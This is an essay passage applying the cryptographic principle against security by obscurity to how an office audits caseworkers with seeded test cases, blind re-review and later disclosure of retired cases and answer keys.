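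Cryptographers have faced a similar conflict since the nineteenth century. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace the modern view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding faults.

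Under the same principle, an office could publish almost everything about its seeded cases, including that they exist, roughly how common they are, how it scores them and what happens after a poor result. It would keep secret only which current cases are seeded. A caseworker who knew the published details would still have to read every file. Blind re-review can be even more open, because the office draws the sample after the caseworker has decided, so there is no test case to recognise.

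Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. An office could similarly publish its test cases, along with the answers it counted as right, after it stops using them. Caseworkers could then challenge wrong answers in the key, and outsiders could judge whether the test was realistic. But a caseworker facing discipline cannot wait until the cases are retired, so the office would have to disclose the relevant ones immediately and replace them.
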